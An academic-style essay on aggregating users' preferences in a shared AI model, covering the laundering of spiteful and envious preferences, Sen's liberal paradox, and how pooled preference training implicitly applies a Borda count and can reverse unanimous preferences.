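Laundering means removing some preferences before aggregation. Harsanyi wanted to remove those based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that our obligations to other people rest on goodwill and sympathy, and that no amount of goodwill towards Bob can oblige us to help him hurt Alice. On his view, Bob still belongs to the moral community and his other preferences count, but his hostile ones are excluded.

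Sen gave a related reason for considering where people's utilities come from. In an example that Chang retells, a poor person gains at a richer person's expense, either because the government redistributes some wealth or because it lets the poor person torture the rich one. If each person's utility is the same in both cases, anyone who judges by utilities alone must rate the cases as equally good.

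The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a broader exclusion in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished personal preferences, for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from external preferences, about what others get. He thought a defensible utilitarianism would count only personal preferences, because counting external ones is "a form of double counting". In the model, Alice's welfare enters the total once through her own utility and again through Bob's. How much help people get then depends partly on how much others like them. If ten friends each have c = 0.5 towards Alice, her welfare counts six times, while that of a newcomer with no friends counts once.

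H. L. A. Hart objected that leaving out external preferences could equally be called undercounting. If Bob cares more about Alice's recovery than about anything in his own life, an assistant that leaves out these preferences ignores most of what he wants, while it counts everything that a selfish user wants. Chang agrees that "double counting" persuades only someone who has already decided that these preferences shouldn't count. Dworkin later said he meant the phrase only as a summary of his argument.

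Dworkin's fuller argument concerns the content of the preferences. A Nazi wants Jews to get less of what they want because they are Jews, but utilitarianism rests on the principle that everyone's preferences count equally. Dworkin concluded that a utilitarian can't stay neutral towards a preference that denies this principle. Chang sees no strict contradiction, since a utilitarian could think the Nazi's theory false and still count his preferences. But the utilitarian would then be making some people's lives worse to act on a theory he rejects.

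Robert Goodin's *Laundering preferences* (1986) compares two ways to stop such preferences from doing harm. An output filter rules out certain results, as a right does, and an input filter keeps certain preferences out of the calculation. An assistant with an output filter might always refuse Bob's requests to lock Alice out of her music account. But Bob's hostility would still influence every decision the filter allows, such as where they go on Saturday. Goodin also thinks that counting a degrading preference shows disrespect to its target, even if it never changes the result.

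Goodin offers several grounds for laundering that appeal to the person's own preferences. Bob might wish he weren't spiteful, in which case ignoring his spite respects what he wants on reflection. Goodin even argues that a sadist who enjoys humiliating people needs society to recognize their dignity, since otherwise humiliating them would be no different from kicking a dog. That argument doesn't apply if Bob just wants Alice to have a bad weekend. Goodin's most practical suggestion is reciprocal forbearance, in which each person gives up meddling on condition that everyone else does too.

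Russell recommends that machines "zero out" what he calls negative-altruism preferences, and he lists pride and envy among them, along with sadism. In the model, this means setting c to 0 whenever it is negative. If the assistant leaves positive values of c unchanged, it still gives popular people extra weight.

### Pride and envy

An envious person minds being behind, which looks different from wanting someone to suffer. Suppose Bob's utility is his own welfare minus e times the gap between Alice's welfare and his:

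V_Bob − e(V_Alice − V_Bob) = (1 + e)V_Bob − eV_Alice.

Dividing by 1 + e doesn't affect his choices and gives a c of −e/(1 + e). If he minds the gap as much as his own welfare, e is 1 and c is −0.5. Alice's pride in being ahead has the same form. *Human Compatible* similarly argues that pride and envy work much as sadism does, because the proud or envious person gains when the other does worse.

But c stays above −1 however large e is, so an envious Bob welcomes anything that raises both people's welfare equally, because it helps him and leaves the gap unchanged. If c were −1.5, he would prefer to avoid such a change.

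A constant c also doesn't capture when envy arises. Wirt (2026), in *Humanomics, Envy, and Social Behavior*, argues that envy requires a perceived position of inferiority, and criticizes a model by Vernon Smith and Bart Wilson that includes "advantageous envy". On Wirt's account, Bob's c should be negative only while he thinks Alice is ahead. What would satisfy Bob also matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many accounts of envy, though not all, include a desire that the rival not have the good. If Bob sees Alice's new bicycle and just wants one like it, the assistant can find him one and has no need to launder his preferences.

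Removing envy can also remove a fair complaint. If the assistant gives Alice 80 of the 100 hours and Bob objects to the gap, he may be envious or he may be right that the division is unfair, and the formula is the same in both cases. A developer who gives such objections no weight needs another way to check that the division is fair.

Competition is harder to classify. Alice can't win a chess tournament unless Bob and the other players lose, but wanting to win doesn't seem malicious. Chang points out that Dworkin never specified what counts as a "good". If satisfying an external preference were itself a good for Bob, every external preference would also be a personal one. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists positional goods, whose value depends on having more than others, and the preferences of evil individuals among the open problems.

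### What is lost if altruism goes too

Dworkin's rule excludes preferences that come from love as well as those that come from hatred. Harsanyi holds in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* that altruistic desires are genuine and can't be reduced to a search for pleasure. Parents who make sacrifices for their children may enjoy doing so, but they do it mainly for the children. An assistant that ignored this would misunderstand much of what parents ask it to do. According to Chang, Harsanyi included altruism towards family and friends among the personal preferences that his theory counts, although elsewhere he seems to have excluded altruistic preferences too.

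In *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, Ng (1999) proposes a finer distinction. If Bob feels happy when Alice does well, his happiness is part of how his own life goes, so it belongs in V_Bob and should count. If he also cares about her welfare beyond any effect on his feelings, Ng leaves that concern out, because including it would count her welfare more than once. This keeps some of the value of friendship without giving extra weight to the welfare of popular people. But if happiness counts, Bob's pleasure in Alice's misery seems to count too. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart accepted this. According to Chang, Smart held that no pleasure is bad in itself and that we dislike sadism because sadists do harm.

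### When laundering overrides a unanimous preference

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a total utility equal to their own welfare minus 1.5 times the other's. The assistant can give them both a welfare of 1 or give them both a welfare of 2.

| Option | Own welfare (Alice, Bob) | Total utility (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| Modest weekend | 1, 1 | −0.5, −0.5 |
| Good weekend | 2, 2 | −1, −1 |

Both prefer the modest weekend, because each would give up a unit of welfare to make the other lose one. A laundering assistant adds up only each person's own welfare, so it picks the good weekend by 4 to 2. This choice violates strong Pareto with respect to their actual preferences.

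An assistant that satisfies Harsanyi's premises for those preferences does worse by another standard. Its objective, apart from a constant, is

w1U_Alice + w2U_Bob = (w1 − 1.5w2)V_Alice + (w2 − 1.5w1)V_Bob.

If w1 and w2 are positive, at least one bracket is negative, so the assistant works against at least one of the people it serves, and against both if the weights are equal.

Milder hostility needn't cause this conflict. If both coefficients are −0.5, the sum of total utilities is half the sum of the two people's own welfare, so laundering doesn't change the ranking. More generally, when both coefficients are between −1 and 1, the laundered sum is also a weighted sum of the total utilities, with positive weights. For example, if Alice cares only about herself and Bob has c = 0.5, weights of 0.5 for her and 1 for him give

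0.5V_Alice + (V_Bob + 0.5V_Alice) = V_Alice + V_Bob.

In such cases, laundering amounts to a choice of weights, which Harsanyi's theorem leaves open anyway.

Goodin's reciprocal forbearance also stops working at a coefficient of −1. Suppose each person can lower the other's welfare by 1 without lowering their own. If both coefficients are −0.5 and both do it, each loses 1 and gains 0.5 from the other's loss, so they would both be better off agreeing not to. If both coefficients are −1.5, each loses 1 and gains 1.5, so they both prefer to go on hurting each other. Laundering then needs a justification outside those preferences, such as Harsanyi's appeal to sympathy.

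Strong altruism can cause the same conflict. Suppose Bob has c = 2 towards Alice and wants to give her his concert ticket, which would lower his welfare by 1.5 and raise hers by 1. His total utility would rise by 0.5 and hers by 1, but their combined welfare would fall by 0.5. A laundering assistant would refuse to transfer the ticket, although it belongs to Bob and both of them want Alice to have it.

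A developer might launder preferences only when people disagree. The assistant would then follow Alice and Bob's actual preferences when they are unanimous, and otherwise compare the sums of their own welfare. Suppose there is a third option besides the two weekends, which gives Alice a welfare of 3 and Bob 0. They disagree about how it compares with each weekend. By total welfare, the good weekend beats the third option by 4 to 3, and the third option beats the modest weekend by 3 to 2. But both people prefer the modest weekend to the good one, so the assistant's ranking is circular. Chang, who wants to keep both fairness and the Pareto principle, constructs rankings that avoid such circles. These rankings violate other conditions that theorists often impose, but he considers those conditions too strict.

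The theorem doesn't determine which preferences the Pareto premise should cover. The same proof yields a weighted sum of V_Alice and V_Bob if we apply the premises to what people want for their own lives, and a weighted sum of U_Alice and U_Bob if we apply them to everything people want. The choice depends on why we want the assistant to respect unanimity. One reason is that it shouldn't impose an option that is worse for everybody, which favours using people's own welfare. Another is that it should do what all its users ask, which favours using their actual preferences.

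The first reason seems stronger in the case of the two weekends. Alice and Bob would each object to the good weekend because the other is doing too well. Their agreement is much like the spurious unanimity that Mongin described, since each supports the modest weekend for a reason the other rejects. The ticket case involves no such conflict of reasons, and the assistant should let Bob give the ticket away.

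### Who decides what to remove

Someone has to draw the line between these cases. Excluding every moral and political preference, as Dworkin's argument suggests, would remove many egalitarian convictions along with the Nazi's. It would also miss some prejudice. Chang describes a white man who is pleased when black people succeed but more pleased when white people do, simply because he sympathizes with white people more readily. He may have no view about who deserves what, so his preference wouldn't count as moral or political. Heath (1988) argues more broadly that applying Harsanyi's theory would probably violate one of its own basic ethical principles and would have disturbing implications for individual liberty.

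Goodin accepts that laundering by officials is paternalistic. He thinks it is milder than other kinds of paternalism because the official only disregards a demand and, on most of the grounds Goodin gives, does so for the sake of something else the person wants. Voters can also judge afterwards whether they are glad the official did so. The developer of a shared assistant is in the official's position, but users may never learn which of their preferences the assistant ignored. If the developer published a list of exclusions, users could at least object to them.

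People also launder their own preferences when they decide things together. Goodin cites observations of village meetings in Thailand, where people often voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, and community-oriented values became more important during the discussion. A developer could use this effect by having Alice and Bob explain their requests to each other. Bob might drop a request if the only reason he could give was that it would annoy Alice. Goodin admits that this would not remove "principled malevolence", since people who are proud of their hostility don't mind stating it.

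### Sen's liberal paradox

Meddlesome preferences cause a conflict even when nobody adds up utilities. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), Sen showed that respecting unanimity can conflict with letting people make their own private choices. In his example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes, and either Bob reads it, Alice reads it, or nobody does.

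Bob disapproves of the book. He would like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Alice enjoy it. Alice would enjoy the book, but she would enjoy making Bob read it even more.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Bob reads | Alice reads | Nobody reads |
| Bob | Nobody reads | Bob reads | Alice reads |

Suppose each person has the final say over their own reading. Alice would rather read the book than leave it unread, so "Alice reads" must rank above "nobody reads". Bob would rather leave it unread than read it, so "nobody reads" must rank above "Bob reads". But both prefer "Bob reads" to "Alice reads", so by the Pareto principle it must rank higher. Each option now ranks below another, so none is best. Sen concluded that a rule that must produce a choice whatever people's preferences are cannot both respect unanimity and give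 at least two people the final say over even one private choice each.

An assistant that maximizes a weighted sum avoids the circle by denying Alice, Bob or both the decision about their own reading. Suppose each person's first choice is worth 1, the second 0.6 and the last 0, and that Alice's weight is w1 and Bob's is w2. Letting Alice decide about her own reading requires 0.6w1 > w2, so her weight must be more than 1.67 times Bob's. Letting Bob decide about his own reading requires w2 > w1 + 0.6w2, so her weight must be less than 0.4 times his. With equal weights, the assistant assigns the book to Bob.

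Sen took the paradox as a reason to reject the Pareto principle as a universal rule. Laundering also violates the principle in this case. If the assistant counts only what each person wants to read, Alice gets the book, although both would prefer Bob to have it.

Allan Gibbard suggested in 1974 that people can waive their rights. If Bob insists on not reading the book, Alice will use her right to read it, which is the outcome he likes least. Under Gibbard's rule, Bob therefore waives his right, Alice keeps hers, and the book goes to Bob. Chang also defends letting people waive their rights, and thinks this follows naturally from liberal principles. The solution is plausible if Bob agrees to the exchange. But to enforce the agreement, the assistant would have to check that Bob reads the book, even though it is supposed to respect his privacy.

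Julian Blau traced the paradox to meddlesome preferences. Bob is meddlesome in Blau's sense because he opposes Alice's private choice and cares more about whether she reads than about whether he does. His ranking shows this without any measure of intensity, because the two options that differ in whether Alice reads are at the top and bottom, while the two that differ in whether he reads are only one place apart. Alice is meddlesome in the same way. With two people, the paradox can arise only if both are meddlesome. We could respond by suspending their rights or by discounting their meddlesome preferences, and discounting leaves each of them in charge of their own reading.

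A shared assistant will more commonly face a request from one user to control another. Suppose Bob asks it to hide thrillers from Alice. Being able to read them is worth 0.6 to her, and preventing her is worth 0.7 to him, so an assistant that adds up total utilities hides them. A developer who thinks Alice's reading is her own business must either exclude Bob's preference or forbid the assistant to act on it. The developer could still let Alice waive this protection, for instance by asking the assistant to lock her games after midnight. But the assistant should get the waiver from Alice herself. If it inferred waivers from people's preferences, as Gibbard's rule does, it could hand Bob the novel without asking him.

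It is not always clear which choices are private. Goodin notes that James Fitzjames Stephen objected to John Stuart Mill that every action affects somebody else. Goodin thinks Mill avoided this objection by defining private actions as those that don't infringe other people's rights, but then we can't use privacy to explain why people have those rights. A developer could ask how a choice affects Bob. If Alice watches films loudly at two in the morning, he loses sleep, and his objection counts as a preference about his own life. If he lies awake only because he disapproves of what she is reading in silence, his loss of sleep is just as real, but most people would still let her read.

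### Whether behaviour reveals the motive

An assistant that launders preferences has to work out why people want things. In Dworkin's example, a white applicant might vote for a law school's exclusion of black students because it improves his chances of admission or because he despises them, and the assistant could not tell which from his vote alone.

The four outings raise the same problem. Suppose Alice cares only about her own outing, so that her original utilities are also her welfare, and treat Bob's original utilities as his total utilities. For any c, subtracting c times Alice's welfare gives a V_Bob that explains his choices perfectly:

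| Bob's c | V_Bob (concert, museum, boat trip, hike) | Highest laundered sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5, −0.1, 0.25, 1 | Hike, 1 |
| 0 | 0, 0.3, 0.5, 1 | Museum, 1.1 |
| −1 | 1, 1.1, 1, 1 | Concert, 2 |

If c is −1, Bob hardly minds where he goes and just wants Alice to have a bad time. If c is 0.5, he likes the hike enough to ask for it even though he feels sorry for her. The assistant can't tell these motives apart by watching him choose between shared outings or gambles over them, because his total utilities are the same in every row. Rescaling Bob's utilities to run from 0 to 1 after laundering adds another difficulty. In the last row, it would turn his slight preference for the museum into a gap of 1, and the assistant would choose the museum.

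Choices that affect only one person give better evidence. If Bob also goes hiking when Alice is away, he probably likes hikes, although he might enjoy them less in company. The assistant could also see what he would give up to change her outcome while his own outing stayed the same. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes money-burning games, in which some people pay to make others worse off. If Bob will pay up to £1 to destroy £4 of Alice's money, his c is −0.25, provided that a pound matters equally to both. If it matters twice as much to her, his c is −0.125. As with other inferred utilities, the assistant can't determine the size of c without a common scale.

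The sign of c is easier to learn than its size, since Bob wouldn't pay to destroy Alice's money out of kindness towards her. But he might do it to punish her for cheating him rather than out of spite. The assistant can remove his hostility without knowing the size of c if it can learn V_Bob from choices that don't affect Alice. It needs the size if it can only observe choices that affect them both, or if the developer wants to keep some of Bob's altruism while limiting the extra weight it gives Alice.

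Once Bob knows that the assistant ignores spite, he has a reason to say that he loves hiking. He could go on a few hikes alone to support the claim. An assistant suspicious enough to discount such evidence would also mistake an honest hiker's preference for spite and book him the concert instead.

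## What training on pooled preference data aggregates

So far, the assistant has known which preferences were Alice's and which were Bob's, but language-model assistants usually learn from data that doesn't record whose preferences are whose. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes how reinforcement learning from human feedback usually works. The developer pools everyone's choices between pairs of responses and fits one reward model, which gives each response a number r. The fit uses the earlier logistic formula for noisy choice, known in this setting as the Bradley–Terry model, with r in place of u and b set to 1.

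The developer then trains the language model to produce responses with high rewards while staying fairly close to its earlier behaviour.

The formula treats disagreement between people as if one person were choosing inconsistently. An assistant that maximizes the expected value of r still satisfies the expected-utility axioms, so by Harsanyi's theorem, either r is a weighted sum of people's utilities (plus a constant) or the assistant violates Pareto indifference.

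### A hidden vote

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that pooled training ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a reward model that can give any option any score.

At the best fit, no small change in r(x) improves the predictions, so x's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, must equal its actual average win rate. Options with higher rewards have higher predicted win rates, so ranking options by reward gives the same order as ranking them by actual average win rate. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo.

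Suppose an assistant has 100 users, of whom 55 have Alice's original utilities for the four outings and 45 have Bob's. They all answer without mistakes.

| Outing | Average win rate | Fitted reward | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concert | 55% | 0.15 | 55 |
| Museum | 51.7% | 0.05 | 57.5 |
| Boat trip | 48.3% | −0.05 | 50 |
| Hike | 45% | −0.15 | 45 |

The reward model ranks the concert first, although the museum has the highest sum. If the two groups were the same size, every outing would win half its comparisons and get the same reward, so the rewards would not reflect the museum's advantage.

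The Borda count sums people's points with equal weights. Each person gives an outing one point for every outing they rank below it, so Alice gives the concert 3, the museum 2, the boat trip 1 and the hike 0. These points depend only on her order, so they would be the same whether she liked the museum almost as much as the concert or hardly more than the boat trip.

The fitted rewards therefore fail Harsanyi's test. All 100 users are indifferent between the boat trip and a coin toss between the concert and the hike, but the toss has an expected reward of 0 and the boat trip has −0.05. If the boat trip were worth 0.51 to everyone instead of 0.5, all of them would prefer it to the toss, but their answers about pairs of outings would stay the same, so the reward model would still give the toss the higher expected reward. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because nobody was asked about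 gambles.

The Borda count also depends on which options people compare. Suppose 60 users prefer answer A to answer B and 40 prefer B, so the reward model ranks A first. The developer then adds a copy of B with a typo in it, which everybody likes less than B. A beats each version of B 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and its own copy 100% of the time, an average of 70%, so the reward model now ranks B first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known faults of the Borda count, which can fail to rank first an option that beats every other option head to head. Halpern and colleagues think near-copies are a particular problem for language models, which produce many versions of the same answer. One remedy gives less weight to answers that have close neighbours, but someone must decide how to measure closeness.

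### A mild majority against a strong minority

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose assistant helps students apply to college. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 well-off users each gain 0.1 in utility if the assistant leaves the grant out, and 20 low-income users each lose 1. Leaving it out lowers the sum of utilities by 12. But 80% of the comparisons favour the answer that omits the grant, so its fitted reward is about 1.4 higher than that of the answer that mentions it.

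Noise in people's choices can correct this. If everyone chooses by the logistic formula with b = 1, Alice, who is nearly indifferent, picks the answer without the grant only 52% of the time, and Bob picks it 27% of the time. That answer wins about 47% of all comparisons, so the reward model ranks the two answers in the same order as the sum does.

The correction has a limit, because nobody can choose an option more than 100% of the time. In an example from *The Sign Estimator*, 70% of users prefer x by 1 and the other 30% prefer y by some larger amount. If that amount is 10, x still wins about 51% of comparisons, although y is better by 2.3 on average. Raising the amount to 1,000 barely changes the win rate.

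The same paper proves more generally that, when utilities are linear in a response's features and the feature differences follow a normal distribution, pooled training weights each user's utility by how uncertain that user's answers are. As a user's preferences get stronger, this weight falls only about as fast as the utility grows, so the user's influence levels off at roughly one full vote per comparison. The paper therefore goes too far in concluding that users with extremely strong preferences end up being ignored.

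No formula can recover the sum from these win rates alone. If every user preferred x by about 0.05, x would also win 51% of the time, and it would have the higher sum. Halpern and colleagues explain that such pairs of populations exist for every noise curve that isn't a straight line. They report that, under some structural assumptions, asking each person two questions instead of one and keeping their answers together can reveal the mix of preferences.

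### When everyone prefers a and the model prefers b

The Borda count does respect unanimity between definite options. If everyone prefers a to b, then a does at least as well as b against every other option and wins every comparison between the two. But this guarantee assumes that the reward model can score each response separately. A real reward model computes scores from features so that it can score responses nobody has compared.

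Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study linear rewards, which multiply each feature by a fixed number and add the results. A small example shows how these can go wrong. The features are length and clarity. Sixty users share Alice's view that a unit of length and a unit of clarity are equally good. Forty share Bob's, who wants short responses and doesn't care about clarity. The training data contain two equally common kinds of comparison:

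- One response is a unit longer than the other and equally clear. The 60 choose the longer one.
- One response is a unit longer and also a unit clearer. The same 60 choose it.

The reward model can match both percentages exactly by assigning a reward of 0.405 to each unit of length and zero to clarity, because adding clarity didn't change how many people chose the longer response.

Now let a be one unit shorter and two units clearer than b. Alice prefers a because the extra clarity outweighs the lost length, and Bob prefers it because it is shorter. Yet the reward model's score for a is 0.405 lower than its score for b. If the data contain 1,000 comparisons of each common kind, it takes about 15 added direct comparisons of a and b before the model scores a higher.

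Ge and colleagues prove that such failures can occur even when every pair appears equally often. A linear reward fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss, or with any of a wide class of other convex losses, can still reverse a unanimous preference. Their proof uses two nearly identical responses, so ranking that pair correctly would hardly improve the overall fit.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare the cause to a limited budget. When people disagree, a large reward gap between two responses fits one side's answers well and the other side's badly, so the best fit keeps the gaps moderate. It allocates them mainly to directions that are common in the data or that separate very different responses. The fitted reward may therefore fail to reflect a unanimous preference in a direction that is rare or separates similar responses.

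Thousands of raters rarely all agree, but Hollender and Kraiczy point out that the voters need not be people. Some developers have a model compare responses according to written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Three principles will often agree, but even when they do, the reward model could give the higher score to the response that is less helpful, less honest and more harmful.

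### Richer models and better data

Unanimity can still fail with a more flexible reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and, under suitable limits on the parameters, for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. But their counterexamples grow with the model. For polynomials of degree d they use d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 4 for a linear reward and 112 for degree 10. So the theorem doesn't imply that a very flexible model will fail on a given small data set.

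Better data can make linear rewards respect unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy show that this happens, under suitable assumptions, if the differences between compared responses point in every direction equally often and all have the same length. With such data, the fitted reward also comes close to Harsanyi's sum. If users answer without mistakes, each one moves the fitted reward towards their own utility by an amount that doesn't depend on how strong their preferences are. The fitted reward then ranks responses by the sum of everyone's utilities after scaling them to equal variance, one of the normalization rules discussed earlier. For the 60 users like Alice and the 40 like Bob, clarity now counts about 17 times as much as length, and a ranks above b.

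Even then, majority consistency can fail. This axiom requires the reward model to produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if one exists. Ge and colleagues treat it as a basic requirement alongside unanimity and construct a voting rule for linear rewards that satisfies both. Their rule fills the ranking from the top, taking options in order of how many head-to-head majority contests they win and skipping any that a linear reward can't place next without breaking unanimity. But majority consistency is the wrong requirement for a developer who wants a sum of utilities. In the Pell Grant example, it would force the assistant to leave the grant out.

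Sometimes no linear reward can satisfy the axioms. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, October 2026) gives an example with three responses whose only feature has the values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward must rank them in that order or the reverse, so it can never put the middle one first, whatever the voters want. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore allow a separate correction to each response's score and compute the smallest total correction that satisfies the axioms. The corrected reward satisfies unanimity and majority consistency for any set of voters, and it ranks first any option that beats all the others head to head. If the total correction is zero, the linear reward already satisfied the axioms. A positive total shows that the linear reward was insufficient only if the gap required between the rewards of ranked options is small enough.

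The corrections apply only to responses in the training data, so a new response gets only the linear score, which can still violate unanimity. A second method penalizes the linear score for each comparison it gets wrong. This reduces the linear score's errors but makes the corrections larger, and it doesn't guarantee that no errors remain.

### Counting only the direction

*The Sign Estimator* aims to recover the average utility itself. Its key assumption is symmetry, meaning that for every user who likes an option more than average, another likes it less than average by the same amount. The majority in any comparison then prefers the option with the higher average utility, so a method that correctly identifies every majority preference also ranks all the options by average utility.

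The standard loss fits the percentage who prefer each option, so it treats a 51% majority and a 90% majority differently. The sign estimator instead minimizes the number of comparisons whose winner the model gets wrong. Finding the exact minimum is computationally hard in general, so the paper replaces the right-or-wrong count with a smooth curve and makes it steeper during training. For linear utilities, the paper proves that the error in the estimated direction shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of comparisons.

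The symmetry assumption rules out the example that motivates the method. When 70% of users prefer x by 1 and 30% prefer y by 10, x wins 51% of comparisons, so the sign estimator also picks x. The estimator corrects the standard method's distortions when strong preferences are evenly balanced, but it can't protect a minority whose preferences are stronger than the majority's. Choices alone don't provide a common scale for comparing people's preferences, so the estimator supplies one by assuming that everyone's answers are equally noisy.

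The paper's utilities are for sure outcomes, while Harsanyi's are for lotteries, a caveat given in the paper. This difference also matters here because the method generally recovers only the order of the average utilities, which is enough to find the best single response but not to compare the boat trip with a coin toss. With linear utilities, it recovers the average up to a positive multiple, which would be enough for lotteries if people's attitudes to risk followed the same linear formula.

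### After the policy is optimized

The developer then uses the reward model to train the language model to earn high reward while staying close to its earlier behaviour. The ideal result multiplies the old probability of each response by e^(βr) and rescales the total to 1. Here r is the response's reward, and β measures how hard the developer optimizes. As Halpern and colleagues note, the responses whose probabilities grow by the largest factor are therefore those with the highest Borda counts.

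Strong optimization can turn a small lead into near certainty. Suppose the assistant originally suggests each of the four outings 25% of the time. With the fitted rewards from the table, it suggests the concert 29% of the time when β is 1 and more than 99% of the time when β is 50. At β = 50, its suggestions barely reflect the 55–45 split among the users, and it nearly always suggests the concert even though the museum has a higher sum.

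Halpern and colleagues also report worst-case bounds on the loss, proved by Gölz and co-authors. In these bounds, everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1, and η measures how consistently people choose. When η is large, the best policy's average utility can be at least about η times that of a policy that maximizes the fitted reward. If each person answers only one question, no method that uses the pooled answers can guarantee a ratio below about η/2. The guarantee gets worse as people answer more consistently, because their answers then reveal less about how much they care.

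Direct preference optimization trains the language model on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) proves that it faces the same trade-off as methods that do fit one. The paper's example has three responses, each of which beats the next 67% of the time in a cycle, so no set of scores can predict all three results. If the features are too coarse to tell two of the responses apart, part of the cycle disappears, but the model also loses a real difference between them. Richer features preserve more of these differences but can expose more cycles that scores can't fit. This result concerns how well scores predict people's choices. Scores equal to a weighted sum of people's utilities would predict a cycle just as badly, but choosing the highest-scoring response would still maximize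 that sum.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, start from how a deployed model affects each user. They cite Harsanyi for the weighted sum and assume that utilities are linear in the features, so each user's expected gain is a linear function of one vector, which they call the model's impact. If the developer averages the users' utilities with the chosen weights and makes the model follow that average with almost no randomness, the weighted sum can get arbitrarily close to its maximum. Harsanyi's objective can therefore be optimized in this setting, but the developer needs to know each user's utility, or at least the weighted average, on a common scale, and pooled comparisons don't provide this information.

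Wojtowicz and colleagues also find a setting in which pooled training treats users more evenly. Suppose people answer without noise and each person supplies the same share of the answers to every question. If the deployed model is given those questions and chooses between options with the fitted probabilities, instead of always taking the one with the higher reward, each user does as well on average as if a randomly selected user made each decision. As with the four films, that rule gives nobody a reason to lie but lowers the total.

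### What experiments have measured

The results so far are proofs about idealized models. The experiments are smaller in scope, and several rely on simulated people.

*The Sign Estimator* tested its method on 200 personas, built from long survey interviews with real people. For 43,834 pairs of responses, GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one to the other. Compared with standard training, the sign estimator reduced the angle between the estimated and true average utility from 63° to 41°, and the share of pairs on which the two disagreed from about 12% to 8%. When the researchers exaggerated the differences between personas, disagreement rose to 18% with standard training and 11% with the sign estimator. The personas didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the gains don't depend on it holding exactly. But the "true" average came from utilities fitted with the same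 noise level for every persona, so the experiment doesn't test whether that common scale is right.

Nasipuri and colleagues found that their linear reward violated the axioms 16% less often than a linear Bradley–Terry model on a data set of human deliberation with a separate record for each annotator. This figure combines violations of unanimity and majority preference, but only violations of unanimity necessarily count against a weighted sum.

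Dong and colleagues used ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and comparisons of chatbot answers. As they gave the reward model more features, the error from merging different responses fell and the error from inconsistent majorities rose. The total error was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

Siththaranjan and colleagues designed a reward model to detect disagreement instead of averaging over it. The model estimates a range of scores for each response. They trained it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others had judged whether a response avoided harm, with no labels showing which standard each rater had used. It identified responses on which the two standards conflicted. Penalizing responses with widely spread scores also made the model much less likely to favour answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. A developer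 could use the same signal to find prompts on which Alice and Bob disagree, and then ask them how much each cares.

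## Objectives that are not weighted sums

A developer who can't settle on weights may look for an objective that doesn't need them. By Harsanyi's theorem, if Alice and Bob obey the expected-utility axioms and agree on the probabilities, an assistant with such an objective must break one of the axioms itself or violate Pareto indifference. Which of these premises it violates depends on the objective.

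### Serving Alice first

Suppose the assistant always does what Alice prefers and considers Bob's preferences only when she is indifferent. This priority order ranks any two lotteries, and its rankings are transitive. It satisfies strong Pareto, because if one person prefers a lottery and the other prefers it or is indifferent, the assistant prefers it too. It also satisfies independence, because adding the same chance of a third lottery to both options shrinks the gap in each person's expected utility but doesn't reverse it.

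The priority order fails continuity, though. The museum is worth 0.8 to Alice and 0.3 to Bob. A gamble with an 80% chance of the concert and a 20% chance of the hike is worth 0.8 to Alice and 0.2 to Bob. The boat trip is worth 0.5 to Alice. The assistant therefore ranks the museum first, the gamble second and the boat trip third. Continuity requires some mixture of the museum and the boat trip to be better than the gamble. But any chance of the boat trip, however small, lowers the mixture's value to Alice below 0.8, so the assistant prefers the gamble to every such mixture.

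No finite weights can represent this ranking. If Bob's weight is 0, the assistant is indifferent between the museum and the gamble. If Alice's weight is 1,000 times Bob's, the weighted sum and the priority order give different results when the gamble's chance of the concert is raised to 80.01%. Alice then prefers the gamble by 0.0001, so the gamble ranks higher in the priority order. Bob loses 0.1001, slightly more than 1,000 times her gain, so the museum has the higher weighted sum. If the ratio is 10,000, the same happens with an 80.001% chance of the concert.

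For the four outings, a weighted sum gives the same order as serving Alice first whenever her weight is more than 1.5 times Bob's. In each problem with finitely many options, the priority assistant's choice maximizes some weighted sum, but no single ratio of weights is large enough for every problem.

Giving up continuity is bad for Bob. The assistant would let him lose his house to give Alice a tiny chance of a slightly better seat. The tie-breaks rarely help him, because an assistant that estimates utilities to several decimal places will hardly ever find Alice exactly indifferent. The developer could treat gaps of less than 0.01 as ties, but this would make the assistant's preferences intransitive. Suppose three options are worth 0.516, 0.508 and 0.5 to Alice, and 0, 0.5 and 1 to Bob. The assistant prefers the second to the first and the third to the second, because Alice's utilities count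 as tied and Bob's decide. But it prefers the first to the third, because the gap between Alice's utilities is then more than 0.01.

### How deployed assistants rank instructions

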